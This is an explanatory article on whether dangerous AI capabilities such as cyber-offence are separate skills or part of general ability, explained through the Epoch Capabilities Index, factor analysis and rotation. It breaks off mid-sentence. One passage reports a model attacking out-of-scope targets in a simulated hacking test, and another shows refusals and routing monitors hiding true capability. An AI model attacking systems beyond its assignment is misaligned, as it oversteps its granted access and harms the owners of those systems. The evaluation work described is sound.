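# Are Dangerous AI Capabilities Separate Skills or Part of General Ability?

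## What it means for a dangerous skill to be separate from general ability

A dangerous capability is a skill of an AI model that could help cause large-scale harm, such as exploiting flaws in software or troubleshooting laboratory work with pathogens. The companies that build the most advanced models test for a short list of such skills, and many have published rules for what they will do if they find one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve of these sets of rules and found that they tend to cover categories fixed in advance, such as cyber-offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the review, most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified.

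Models tend to improve at many things at once. One that does well in mathematics usually also does well in programming and in questions about law or medicine. So cyber-offence might just be general ability applied to a harmful task. Or it might be partly a separate skill, which can exceed general ability, lag behind it, or be removed by the right training without affecting the model's other abilities.

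If dangerous skills follow general ability, developers and governments could watch one general index for warning of all of them, including those the rulebooks don't list. Otherwise, each skill needs its own test, and a skill that nobody tests for can emerge unnoticed.

OpenAI has recently moved towards the single index. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that one number, perplexity, largely describes the range of what models can do. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Eight days later, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* to base shared capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations.

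### Models as exam candidates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, much as a school records each pupil's marks in each exam. Psychologists have analysed tables like this for more than a century, and their methods also apply to AI models' scores.

Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the scores on two tests move together across models. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no such relation. When many tests correlate, they may all depend on something nobody measured directly. Analysts call such an unobserved variable a factor, and they infer it from how the scores vary together. If scores on every test in the set rise with the same factor, it is a general factor.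 A general factor describes differences between models and is not a component inside any one of them.

The comparison with pupils is weak in one respect, because AI models differ in something like age. If the mark book covered children from six to sixteen, reading, arithmetic and shoe size would all correlate strongly because older children have more of each, not because bigger feet help with arithmetic. Similarly, training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, varies enormously between AI models, and newer models usually have better data and methods as well. A strong general factor may therefore reflect developers' habit of raising many skills together. Only an experiment that tries to raise one skill alone can show whether that is possible.

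Another difference from a school is that few models have sat all the papers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, deals with the gaps in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model. It borrows from item response theory, a family of methods that examiners developed to compare students who took different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the calculation gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, chosen to fit all the known scores together:

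expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores change around that point. Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark make it possible to place the two on one scale. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so an ECI of 140 only means halfway between those two models.

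All this assumes that one number can stand for a model's abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, say that it cannot, and that they made the assumption for simplicity, to see how well it would work. It worked fairly well. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and on benchmarks with more than 40 scores the single number accounted for about 81% of the variation on average. The errors differed by company. Anthropic's models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that different companies optimise for different things.

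Narrow specialists are a more worrying case for dangerous skills. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI while being very capable in its own domain. Epoch also publishes scores for single domains on the same scale. A model with a general ECI of 155 can, for example, be as good at mathematics as one would expect of a model at 160. Epoch's Cyber ECI uses many tests that are not part of the general index.

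An index can also fail because it measures general ability badly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that perplexity reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and that differences in data and text encoding make it hard to compare across companies. On OpenAI's published figures, he notes, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although almost three years separate them. Yet Ho and colleagues put GPT-5, an earlier model than GPT-5.2, far above GPT-4 on their scale, at 2.65 against 1.60. Most of the gain came from later stages of training. If a dangerous skill had grown over those years while perplexity barely changed, that would be evidence that perplexity is a poor measure of general ability, but it would not show whether the skill was separate from general ability.

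### Three hypotheses

Three positions cover most of the ground.

Under the general-ability-only hypothesis, a model's score on a cyber test depends only on its general ability, the difficulty of the test, and some noise. Models do not differ in a separate cyber skill. Similarly, among models with broad training, knowledge of viruses increases with general ability in a fixed relation. This is compatible with a model needing to read some biology to know about viruses.

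A dangerous skill could depend on both general ability and something specific to its domain. General ability would still affect scores on every test. But models would also differ in something that raises or lowers their scores across cyber tests and not on tests of biology or history. Statisticians call this second influence a group factor.

If cyber-offence and biology are independent skills, they are as unrelated as singing and chess, and knowing how good a model is at one doesn't help predict how good it is at the other.

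| | General ability only | General ability plus a domain part | Independent skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations between tests | Positive throughout, and no higher within a domain than general ability implies | Positive throughout, with an extra margin within each domain | Positive within a domain, near zero between domains |
| What remains after allowing for general ability | Noise and the quirks of single tests | A pattern common to the tests of one domain | Almost everything |
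| Forecasts of a dangerous skill from a general index | Good, once the difficulty of the dangerous task is known | Right on average, wrong for specialised models | No better than guessing |
| Training aimed at one skill | Moves the other skills too, or fails | Moves the target more than the rest | Moves the target alone |

A high correlation between a cyber test and a general index is evidence against independent skills, but it does little to decide between the other two hypotheses, since both predict it. Any correlation between two cyber tests beyond what general ability explains is more informative. If general ability alone implies a correlation of 0.64 and the observed correlation is 0.80, the excess suggests that the tests share something besides general ability. A single cyber test could not show this, because an odd result might come from the wording of its questions or the software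 it runs on.

The domain part can also be of any size, and its average size may be misleading. Suppose it accounts for 5% of the differences in cyber scores among ordinary models. A general index would then forecast nearly all of their scores very well. But developers trained those models on broadly similar mixtures of data. A developer building a model to attack software could push its domain part far outside the range in the analysis, and the index would not reveal the change. For safety, the rare exception may matter more than the average, so correlations across existing models and experiments on single models are useful for somewhat different questions.

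### Difficulty is not dimension

The time at which each danger arrived may not settle whether it is a separate skill. OpenAI's decisions under its Preparedness Framework, a rulebook with levels named High and Critical, came at quite different times for different domains.

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry. The bar for High in biology was that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met this bar and treated it as High as a precaution. Fortune (2025) reported that no earlier OpenAI product had received that classification. OpenAI did not classify the same model as High in cyber or AI research, according to the post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*.

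OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card* described a programming model as very capable in cyber but still below High, and forecast that models would reach High soon. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) classified a model as High in cyber, again as a precaution, but still placed it below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, named the company's first Critical model in cyber. A model is Critical in cyber if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

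Biology reached High about seven months before cyber did, but this doesn't show that they are separate skills, because a single rising ability crosses different thresholds at different times. A child whose reading is improving passes the test for eight-year-olds before the one for twelve-year-olds. Cyber itself reached High in February and Critical in September, and that gap doesn't suggest two kinds of cyber skill. The High thresholds in biology and cyber were also not set at the same level, since OpenAI defines each by the harm it fears and there is no common unit for comparing them.

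The dates also reflect decisions about how to classify models. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that ChatGPT agent performed much like earlier models, such as o3, on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities, so the classification changed without a comparable jump in measured skill.

Uneven scores, like uneven dates, can misleadingly suggest separate skills. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but scores rise more steeply with ability on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. The weaker model looks better suited to WeirdML and the stronger one to ARC-AGI, even though the formula that produced all four figures includes only one ability.

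A reversal between models, where model A is clearly better at cyber and model B is clearly better at biology, is better evidence of a second dimension. If one ability determined the scores, a model that beat another on one test would beat it on every test, apart from noise and tests so easy or hard that all models tie. The Anthropic and Google models, which lean in opposite directions on programming and images, are a mild, harmless example of a reversal.

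If dangerous skills depend entirely on general ability, even a perfect index of that ability can warn of a skill only after someone has worked out the level at which the skill appears. Pachocki reports that cyber and mathematical abilities appeared after perplexity, as OpenAI plots it, fell below 0.8, and that it was not clear beforehand where they would appear. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on that axis.

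### Ability is not willingness

A model may score low on a test because it refused the task, even if it has the skill. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so this happens most on tests of dangerous skills.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Anyone who counted refusals as failures would rank Astra as less capable at hacking. OpenAI assesses Astra as considerably more capable, based on tests using the access it gives approved defenders rather than the default product. Other safeguards can also lower a score. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors for GPT-5.3-Codex that send risky traffic to GPT-5.2, a less cyber-capable model, so an outside tester could end up grading GPT-5.2 instead.

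Refusals can make a dangerous skill look separate from general ability when it isn't. Suppose that some companies train their models to refuse questions about pathogens and others do not. The refusing models would do badly on all the hazardous biology tests while keeping their scores elsewhere, and an analyst would find a group factor for biology that reflected company policy. Refusals can also hide a model's unusually high skill in one area by lowering its score there to an ordinary level. Comparisons of ability therefore need versions of the models without the safeguards, or at least a separate count of refusals.

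Willingness can also differ in the other direction. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and left tempting targets outside the assignment. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This result reflects inclination, so Astra's zero doesn't show that it was unable to break in.

### The older debate about people

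The dispute over human intelligence followed a similar course. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and proposed a general factor, later known as *g*, together with a specific factor for each test. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone gave university students a large battery of tests and described the results in terms of several separate abilities, including verbal comprehension, number, spatial reasoning and memory, with no general factor. He later accepted that these abilities correlate with one another, which allowed for a general factor above them. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 data sets that arranged human abilities in three layers, with many narrow skills at the bottom, a handful of broad abilities above them, and one general factor at the top. The dispute was partly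 about method, because the same table of correlations can yield one dominant factor or several separate ones, depending on the axes the analyst chooses.

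## How factor analysis tests for a separate skill

Spearman and Thurstone disagreed about the number of factors, but they used versions of the same statistical model. In this model, each test score is a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus a remainder specific to that test. To test whether cyber-offence is a separate skill, an analyst can fit one version with a cyber factor and one without, and check which better reproduces the correlations between real scores.

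### The common-factor model

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the basic equation, which describes the scores of a single AI model:

x = Λf + ε

Here x is a column of the model's scores on p tests, and f is a column of its values on k factors, where k is smaller than p. Λ (lambda) is a table of loadings, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. A loading is how much a test score rises when the factor rises by one unit. The remainders, ε (epsilon), cover everything else that affected each score, such as luck or an awkward answer format.

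Nobody can observe f, so nobody can check the equation for one AI model. It does have a testable consequence for a whole table of scores. If the remainders have no correlation with the factors or with each other, the covariances between the tests must equal

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

Σ (sigma) is a table with a row and a column for every test, and its entries are correlations when the scores are standardised. Φ (phi) contains the correlations between the factors. The raised T means that the rows and columns of Λ are swapped. Ψ (psi) has the variances of the remainders on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

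When each test depends on only one factor, the correlation between two tests is the first test's loading, times the correlation between the two factors, times the second test's loading. Two cyber tests that both load 0.9 on one cyber factor should correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The factor explains 81% of each test's variance, a share called the test's communality. The other 19% is its uniqueness.

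Because Ψ has zeros off the diagonal, any correlation between two tests has to come from the factors. If two cyber tests correlate more strongly than a general factor implies, the analyst must either add a factor or allow the two remainders to correlate. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, warns that either change needs an explanation based on the content of the tests. The extra correlation may come from a shared hacking skill, but it may also come from a shared software environment that some models handle badly.

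Researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA), a similar method, in place of factor analysis. A principal component is a weighted sum of the observed scores. The first component uses the weights that give this sum the largest possible variance, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. Kearns shows that PCA amounts to the factor model with the remainder term, ε, set to zero. Without that term, a component mixes what the tests share with what is specific to each. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Benchmarks to Skills* that one erratic test can therefore dominate a component.

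The difference between factor analysis and PCA may be small for forecasting. Kearns predicted models' scores on each of 19 reasoning tasks from their scores on the other 18. A version that used factors and model size had a smaller error than PCA on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average difference was not statistically significant. The choice of method matters more for deciding whether a skill is separate, because that question is about what tests share.

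### From a table of scores to factors

Researchers first choose which models and tests to include, and this choice limits what the analysis can find. For example, the analysis cannot reveal a cyber factor if only one of the tests measures cyber skill.

The analyst then standardises the scores to put them on a common scale, subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation so that every test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Percentages need more care because they stop at 0 and 100. One remedy is the logit transformation, ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the score as a fraction, which stretches the scale near both ends. A rise from 50% to 90% becomes 2.2 units, and a rise from 90% to 99% becomes 2.4. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no logit, so the analyst has to adjust it slightly. On multiple-choice tests, Kearns also subtracts the score a model would get by guessing.

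Transforming the scores can change the result a great deal. Among the 4,395 models in Kearns's data, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance with raw scores and 41% with transformed ones. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports the opposite effect on a leaderboard of frontier models, where the transformation raised the largest factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%.

Most score tables also have gaps. Zhu started with 548 configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting), and only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) had complete scores on five well-known benchmarks for only 19 models. Dropping the incomplete rows discards a lot of data, and the remaining models may be unusual, since developers choose which results to publish.

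Filling in missing scores can make the general factor look too strong. If an analyst predicts the missing cyber scores from a general index, the predicted scores will follow general ability exactly. It is safer to fit the statistical model only to the scores that exist, as Epoch AI does for its single index.

A computer then searches for the loadings, factor correlations and remainder variances that bring Σ close to the observed correlations. Maimon and colleagues use principal axis factoring, which minimises the squared differences between Σ and the observed correlations. Zhu uses maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed data most probable. Neither method gives a unique set of loadings, because rotated versions of a solution fit equally well.

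After choosing the number of factors, the analyst's last step is to read the loadings. Tests that load highly on the same factor presumably have something in common, and the analyst names the factor after it. The name is a guess and doesn't affect the mathematics. Maimon and colleagues had language models propose the names.

### Deciding how many factors to keep

*Risky Business*, an article about survey research, calls choosing the number of factors the most important decision in factor analysis. The popular rules for choosing this number rely on eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the amount of variance that a principal component captures. Each test's scores are standardised to have a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues for twelve tests add up to 12, and a component with an eigenvalue of 6 captures half of the total variance.

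Under the eigenvalue rule, or Kaiser criterion, an analyst keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because a factor should explain at least as much variance as a single test does. A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the analyst looks for the bend after which the curve flattens. Analysts judge this by eye, so they can disagree about where the bend is.

In 1965 the psychologist John Horn proposed parallel analysis, which compares the eigenvalues of the real data with those of random data. As Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper (2021) describe it in *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, the analyst generates perhaps 100 tables of random numbers, each with as many rows and columns as the real one, and calculates their eigenvalues. The first factor is kept if its eigenvalue is higher than, say, 95% of the first eigenvalues from the random tables. The analyst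 then compares the second eigenvalue with the second eigenvalues from the random tables, and continues in this way until a factor fails the test.

The comparison is useful because some eigenvalues exceed 1 by chance alone. Maimon and colleagues kept eight factors from 60 models and 44 tests, using the eigenvalue rule and a target for the total variance explained. By a standard approximation, a table of pure noise that size would have a largest eigenvalue of about (1 + √(44/60))² ≈ 3.4, so an eigenvalue a little above 1 is weak evidence of a skill.

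Parallel analysis can also find too few factors when the first factor is very strong. The eigenvalues have a fixed total, so a large first one leaves little for the rest. Yet the second must still exceed the second eigenvalue of random tables that contain no factor. Cosemans and colleagues describe a revised version that compares it with the second eigenvalue of simulated data containing one factor, which is a more suitable standard.

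In Zhu's data, the first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of 12, which left 2.47 for the other eleven, or 0.22 each on average. The second was 0.91, about four times that average but below the 1.57 threshold set by parallel analysis, so Zhu kept one factor. In another test, Zhu found that several factors predicted a held-out benchmark better than a single index did when the prediction method was linear. The single index did better with methods based on decision trees, so the evidence for extra dimensions is suggestive at best.

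Parallel analysis can find additional factors even when the first is strong. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, and up to three factors passed parallel analysis.

### Two skills that look like one

A hypothetical example shows how easily these rules can miss a separate skill. Its numbers are calculated from assumed loadings, not taken from a study.

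Suppose that cyber and biology are separate skills with a correlation of 0.75 across models, so models good at one are usually good at the other. A battery contains three tests of each skill, and each test loads 0.9 on its own skill's factor. Two tests of the same skill then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while a cyber test and a biology test correlate at 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.6075.

Because the table is so regular, its eigenvalues are easy to find by hand. The first component gives all six tests equal weight, and its eigenvalue is the sum of any row of the table:

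1 + 2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.6075 = 4.44

The second component is the contrast between the two domains, with positive weights on the cyber tests and negative weights on the biology tests:

1 + 2 × 0.81 − 3 × 0.6075 = 0.80

The other four components are contrasts between tests of the same domain, and each has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The six eigenvalues add up to 6, as they should for six tests.

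The first component explains 4.44 / 6 = 74% of the variance, and the eigenvalue rule keeps one factor. An analyst who stopped there would conclude that cyber and biology are a single ability, although the example contains two. A large first component therefore does not rule out a separate skill.

Collecting scores from more models wouldn't help, because the second eigenvalue of random data stays above 1 however many models there are. Ordinary parallel analysis would therefore also keep one factor. The revised version would probably do better. If a single factor with equal loadings produced the first eigenvalue of 4.44, the other five eigenvalues would add up to 1.56 and average 0.31. The second eigenvalue, 0.80, is well above that average.

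Adding tests does change the answer, even though the skills stay the same:

| Tests per domain | First component's share of variance | Second eigenvalue | Factors kept by the eigenvalue rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 0.80 | 1 |
| 4 | 73% | 1.00 | Borderline |
| 5 | 73% | 1.20 | 2 |

The first component's share of the variance barely changes whether or not a second skill exists, so it provides almost no evidence either way. The number of factors retained under the rule depends partly on how many cyber and biology tests people have written.

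### Testing a structure chosen in advance

The analyses described so far are exploratory, because any test may load on any factor and the analyst interprets the pattern afterwards. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher starts with a hypothesis and sets some loadings to zero. For example, one model might let the three cyber tests load only on a cyber factor and the three biology tests only on a biology factor, while another might use a single factor for all six. The researcher fits both models and compares how well they reproduce the correlations between the tests.

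Two common measures of fit are the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) and the comparative fit index (CFI). RMSEA measures the mismatch between the observed and implied tables per degree of freedom, so 0 is perfect. The degrees of freedom are the number of correlations minus the number of quantities the researcher estimated from them. CFI measures how far a model improves on a baseline in which no tests correlate, and 1 is perfect. Federiakin counts an RMSEA below 0.08 as acceptable and below 0.05 as good, and a CFI above 0.90 as acceptable and above 0.95 as good. Kearns accepts an RMSEA of up to 0.10, so the cut-offs are partly convention.

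In the six-test example, the best one-factor model gives every test a loading of about 0.83, which implies a correlation of 0.69 between every pair of tests. That is too low for pairs within a domain and too high for pairs from different domains. With unlimited data, the one-factor model would have an RMSEA of 0.34 and a CFI of 0.81, both clearly unacceptable, while the two-factor model would fit perfectly. Model fit therefore rules out a single factor here, although the eigenvalue rule would accept one for the same correlations.

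With real data, a good fit needs to be checked against answers held back from the fitting, because a flexible structure can fit accidents of the data. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted six rival structures to answers from more than 4,000 AI models and got RMSEA values between 0.04 and 0.09. The structure with the lowest RMSEA was among the worst at predicting held-back answers. Its predictions ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 77% of the time, compared with 95% for a simpler structure with an RMSEA of 0.05. The researchers also shuffled the questions between benchmarks and refitted the structures to see how much of the fit depended on the real grouping.

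### When the data are single answers

A benchmark average doesn't show which questions an AI model answered correctly. A model either solves a hacking challenge or it doesn't, and a straight line fitted to such results can predict a chance of success below 0% or above 100%. Item response theory avoids this by using the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI applies to whole benchmarks. For a single question, *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) writes the model's ability as θ (theta), the question's difficulty as b and the slope as a. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses this form to estimate language models' abilities, so easy and hard questions affect the estimate differently. For multiple-choice questions, a third parameter raises the bottom of the curve to the success rate of guessing.

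With only one ability in the formula, the method cannot show that a benchmark combines two, as *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) points out. The multidimensional version gives each AI model several abilities and each question a weight for each of them. With a general ability θ₁ and a cyber ability θ₂, it becomes

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)))

Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other. Suppose a hacking challenge has a weight of 1.5 on general ability, a weight of 1 on cyber ability, and a threshold b of 1. A model with a general ability of 1 and a cyber ability of 0 has a 62% chance of solving it, and so does a model with a general ability of 0.5 and a cyber ability of 0.75. On a history question with the same threshold and general weight but no cyber weight, the first model still has a 62% chance, while the second has a 44% chance. The method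 can distinguish general from specialised ability only if the battery contains questions that use them in different proportions.

Like factor analysis, multidimensional item response theory can be exploratory or confirmatory. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* favours the confirmatory kind, because dimensions that are named only after the analysis are not a hypothesis the data could have rejected. The study took the structure for its model from the designers of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

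Item response theory suits a set of hacking challenges or exam questions when the answers are public and many models have attempted them. It needs a lot of data because the usual form has two parameters per question. Federiakin notes that too few AI models exist to estimate all the parameters for large benchmarks. He therefore averages the answers within each benchmark and runs factor analysis on the logit-transformed scores. Hardy and colleagues instead repeatedly draw small random sets of questions and combine the results.

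Both methods assume that answers to different questions are unrelated after controlling for ability. Questions about the same passage or piece of software can violate this assumption and produce a factor that does not reflect skill.

### What a fair test needs

Each domain needs at least three tests. Two cyber tests have only one excess correlation after general ability is accounted for, which isn't enough to work out both tests' loadings on a separate cyber factor. With three tests there are three excess correlations, enough to work out all three loadings.

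The battery also needs several domains, most of them harmless. In the six-test example, cyber and biology could correlate at 0.75 because each correlates at 0.87 with general ability, since 0.87 × 0.87 is about 0.75. But cyber could also be identical to general ability, with biology correlating with it at 0.75. Cyber is partly a separate skill in the first case but not in the second. Six tests from two domains cannot distinguish these cases, but adding tests of mathematics, law or history could.

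The scores must measure ability over the whole range of models. Refusals can produce what looks like a separate biology factor, and so can tests that are too easy. If most models get nearly everything right on the biology tests, the few remaining errors are mostly accidents, so the scores correlate less with those on other tests. Biology then looks like a separate skill only because its tests are easy. Cyber tests so hard that most models score zero cause the same problem.

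The models should be independent of each other. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on public leaderboards are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. A hundred slightly altered copies of one model add little information, and they can create a factor by themselves. If one company trained its models on an unusual amount of security code, a leaderboard full of versions of those models would show a cyber factor that might not appear among other models.

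An analyst should therefore check that the structure holds in different model families. One tool is Tucker's congruence coefficient, which compares a factor's loadings in two groups of models. If x and y are the two lists of loadings, the coefficient is

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

where Σ now means adding up over the tests. Analysts usually treat a value of 0.95 or more as showing the same factor. But the coefficient is generous to general factors. Suppose that three cyber tests load 0.9 and three biology tests load 0.5 in one family, and the other way round in another. The patterns are opposite, yet the coefficient is 0.85, simply because all the loadings are positive. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reduces this risk by comparing the coefficient with its value after shuffling the data.

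### Why a few dozen models are a small sample

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) states that a valid factor analysis requires more than 100 models. The threshold isn't sharp, because fewer models are needed when loadings are strong and each factor has many tests. But a few dozen models is a small sample for this question, because the evidence for a separate skill is a difference between correlations, and correlations from small samples are imprecise.

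In the six-test example, the true correlations were 0.81 within a domain and 0.61 between domains. With 30 models, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.63 to 0.91 around the within-domain correlation and from about 0.32 to 0.79 around the between-domain correlation. These intervals overlap so much that factor analysis could easily fail to separate the domains. With 400 independent models, the intervals would be 0.77 to 0.84 and 0.54 to 0.67, which don't overlap.

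The number of factors an analyst finds can also depend on the sample. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* used prompts and training to make variants of three base models, and scored each variant on 19 behavioural traits. Parallel analysis supported three or four factors with 73 to 89 variants of each model, but only one or two with 14 to 18. The smaller sets also left out whole types of variant, so their size may not be the only reason for the difference.

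More frontier models are hard to find because few companies build them, and some entries are the same model at different settings. For example, Zhu's 96 complete configurations came from 89 distinct models. Kearns doubts that AI models form a statistical population, because companies may release only those that do well in internal tests and the field changes too quickly for a sample to stay representative.

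Adding older and weaker models makes the sample larger, but it also widens the range of general ability, which strengthens the first factor. Zhu tries to correct for this by subtracting the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. This also removes some real differences in ability, since newer models are better.

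## How rotation hides or reveals a general factor

Infinitely many other sets of loadings reproduce the correlations between tests exactly as well as the set a computer finds. Some of these sets contain a general factor and others don't. Analysts choose among them in a step called rotation.

### Why loadings are not unique

When the factors are uncorrelated, the factor model implies the table of correlations Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ. Now take any orthogonal matrix T, a square table of numbers that turns or reflects the factor axes while keeping them at right angles. Multiplying T by Tᵀ gives the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. If an analyst replaces the loadings Λ with ΛT, then

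(ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ = ΛTTᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

and Σ stays the same. So do RMSEA, CFI and every other measure of fit that depends on Σ, and collecting scores from more AI models can't break the tie. Each model's factor values change from f to Tᵀf, which leaves its predicted scores as they were. In the same way, a surveyor can place a hill three kilometres east and four kilometres north of a town, or five kilometres along a certain road, without moving the hill.

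Rotating k factors involves choosing k(k − 1)/2 angles, which is one angle for two factors and 28 for eight. Rotation changes how the factors divide a test's communality between them, but not the communality itself.

The six-test example has three cyber tests and three biology tests, each loading 0.9 on its own skill, and the two skills correlate at 0.75. Software usually starts by placing the first factor in the direction that explains the most shared variance. Here that factor explains 3 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.6075 = 4.25, and the six tests contribute equally, so each loads √(4.25 / 6) = 0.84. The second factor contrasts the two domains and explains 3 × 0.81 − 3 × 0.6075 = 0.61, so the cyber tests load +0.32 on it and the biology tests −0.32.

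This unrotated solution looks like strong general ability plus a slight leaning towards cyber or biology, but a general first factor is almost guaranteed. By a theorem about matrices with only positive entries, whenever all the tests correlate positively, the first component has positive weights on every one of them. If the two skills correlated at just 0.05, all six tests would still load at 0.65 on the unrotated first factor, and at ±0.62 on the contrast between cyber and biology. An analyst who read only the first column would conclude that there was a general factor, even though the two skills were nearly unrelated.

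### What varimax and oblique rotation aim for

Thurstone wanted what he called simple structure, in which each test depends on few factors and each factor has high loadings on some tests and loadings near zero on the rest. Analysts at first rotated the axes by eye, using graphs. In the early 1950s several psychologists instead proposed choosing the rotation that maximises the sum of the fourth powers of the loadings, a method now known as quartimax. This tends to concentrate each test's loadings on one factor. It can be the same factor for every test, so quartimax often produces a general factor.

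Henry Kaiser regarded that as a bias, and in 1958 he published varimax to correct it. Varimax squares the loadings in the table, calculates the variance of the squares within each column, and rotates the axes until the sum of these variances is as large as possible. The variance is high for a column with some large loadings and some small ones, and zero for a column with equal loadings, which is what a pure general factor looks like.

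In the example, the squared loadings within each unrotated column are all equal, so the varimax total is zero, the lowest possible value. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the highest. A cyber test then loads (0.84 + 0.32) / √2 = 0.82 on one factor and (0.84 − 0.32) / √2 = 0.37 on the other, and a biology test has these loadings reversed. The analyst would label the factors "cyber" and "biology" and report that they are uncorrelated, because varimax keeps the axes at right angles. The general factor is now spread across both columns, and the only remaining sign of it is that every test has a positive loading of 0.37 on the other domain's factor.

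In this example, varimax rotates the axes by 45 degrees for any correlation between the skills below 1. At a correlation of 0.99, the skills would be practically identical, yet varimax would still produce two factors, with loadings of 0.68 and 0.59. Quartimax keeps the general factor if the correlation is above 0.71 and gives the varimax solution below that. With a few dozen models, we can't distinguish a correlation of 0.75 from one of 0.70, so whether the general factor appears could depend on chance.

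Oblique rotations, such as oblimin and promax, don't require the axes to stay at right angles. If an oblique rotation reaches perfect simple structure in the example, each test loads 0.90 on its own domain and 0 on the other, and the two factors correlate at 0.75. This is how the example was built, so it is arguably the most faithful description. But the loadings alone still show no general factor. The overlap between the skills now appears only in Φ, the table of correlations between factors.

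*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) uses oblimin rotation and reports three factors, whose correlations with one another range from 0.22 to 0.51. It concludes that language models' capabilities are not monolithic. The positive correlations are still consistent with a general factor above the three.

The proof that loadings are not unique uses only correlations. The full distribution of scores contains more information, which can partly solve the problem. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, show that varimax can recover the true axes if, among other conditions, the factors are leptokurtic. This means that more models lie very close to the average, and more lie very far from it, than under a normal distribution. A cyber factor might meet this condition if most models had no unusual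 cyber skill and a few specialised ones had a great deal.

This takes more data the closer the factors are to a normal distribution. Kurtosis, κ, measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. According to *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022), the sample size that guarantees recovery grows roughly as 1 / (κ − 3)² when κ is near 3. If κ gets ten times closer to 3, the guarantee therefore requires about a hundred times as much data, although a smaller sample might also be enough. With a few dozen frontier models, an analyst probably can't rely on this method.

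### Second-order and bifactor models

If oblique factors correlate, an analyst can treat them as tests and look for a more general factor that explains their correlations. This is called a second-order model. In the example, cyber skill would equal γ times general ability plus a part specific to cyber, where γ (gamma) is the loading of cyber skill on general ability. General ability then affects scores on a hacking test only through cyber skill.

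Schmid and Leiman (1957), in *The development of hierarchical factor solutions*, showed how to rewrite such a model so that all its factors are uncorrelated. Suppose that a test loads λ on cyber skill. Then

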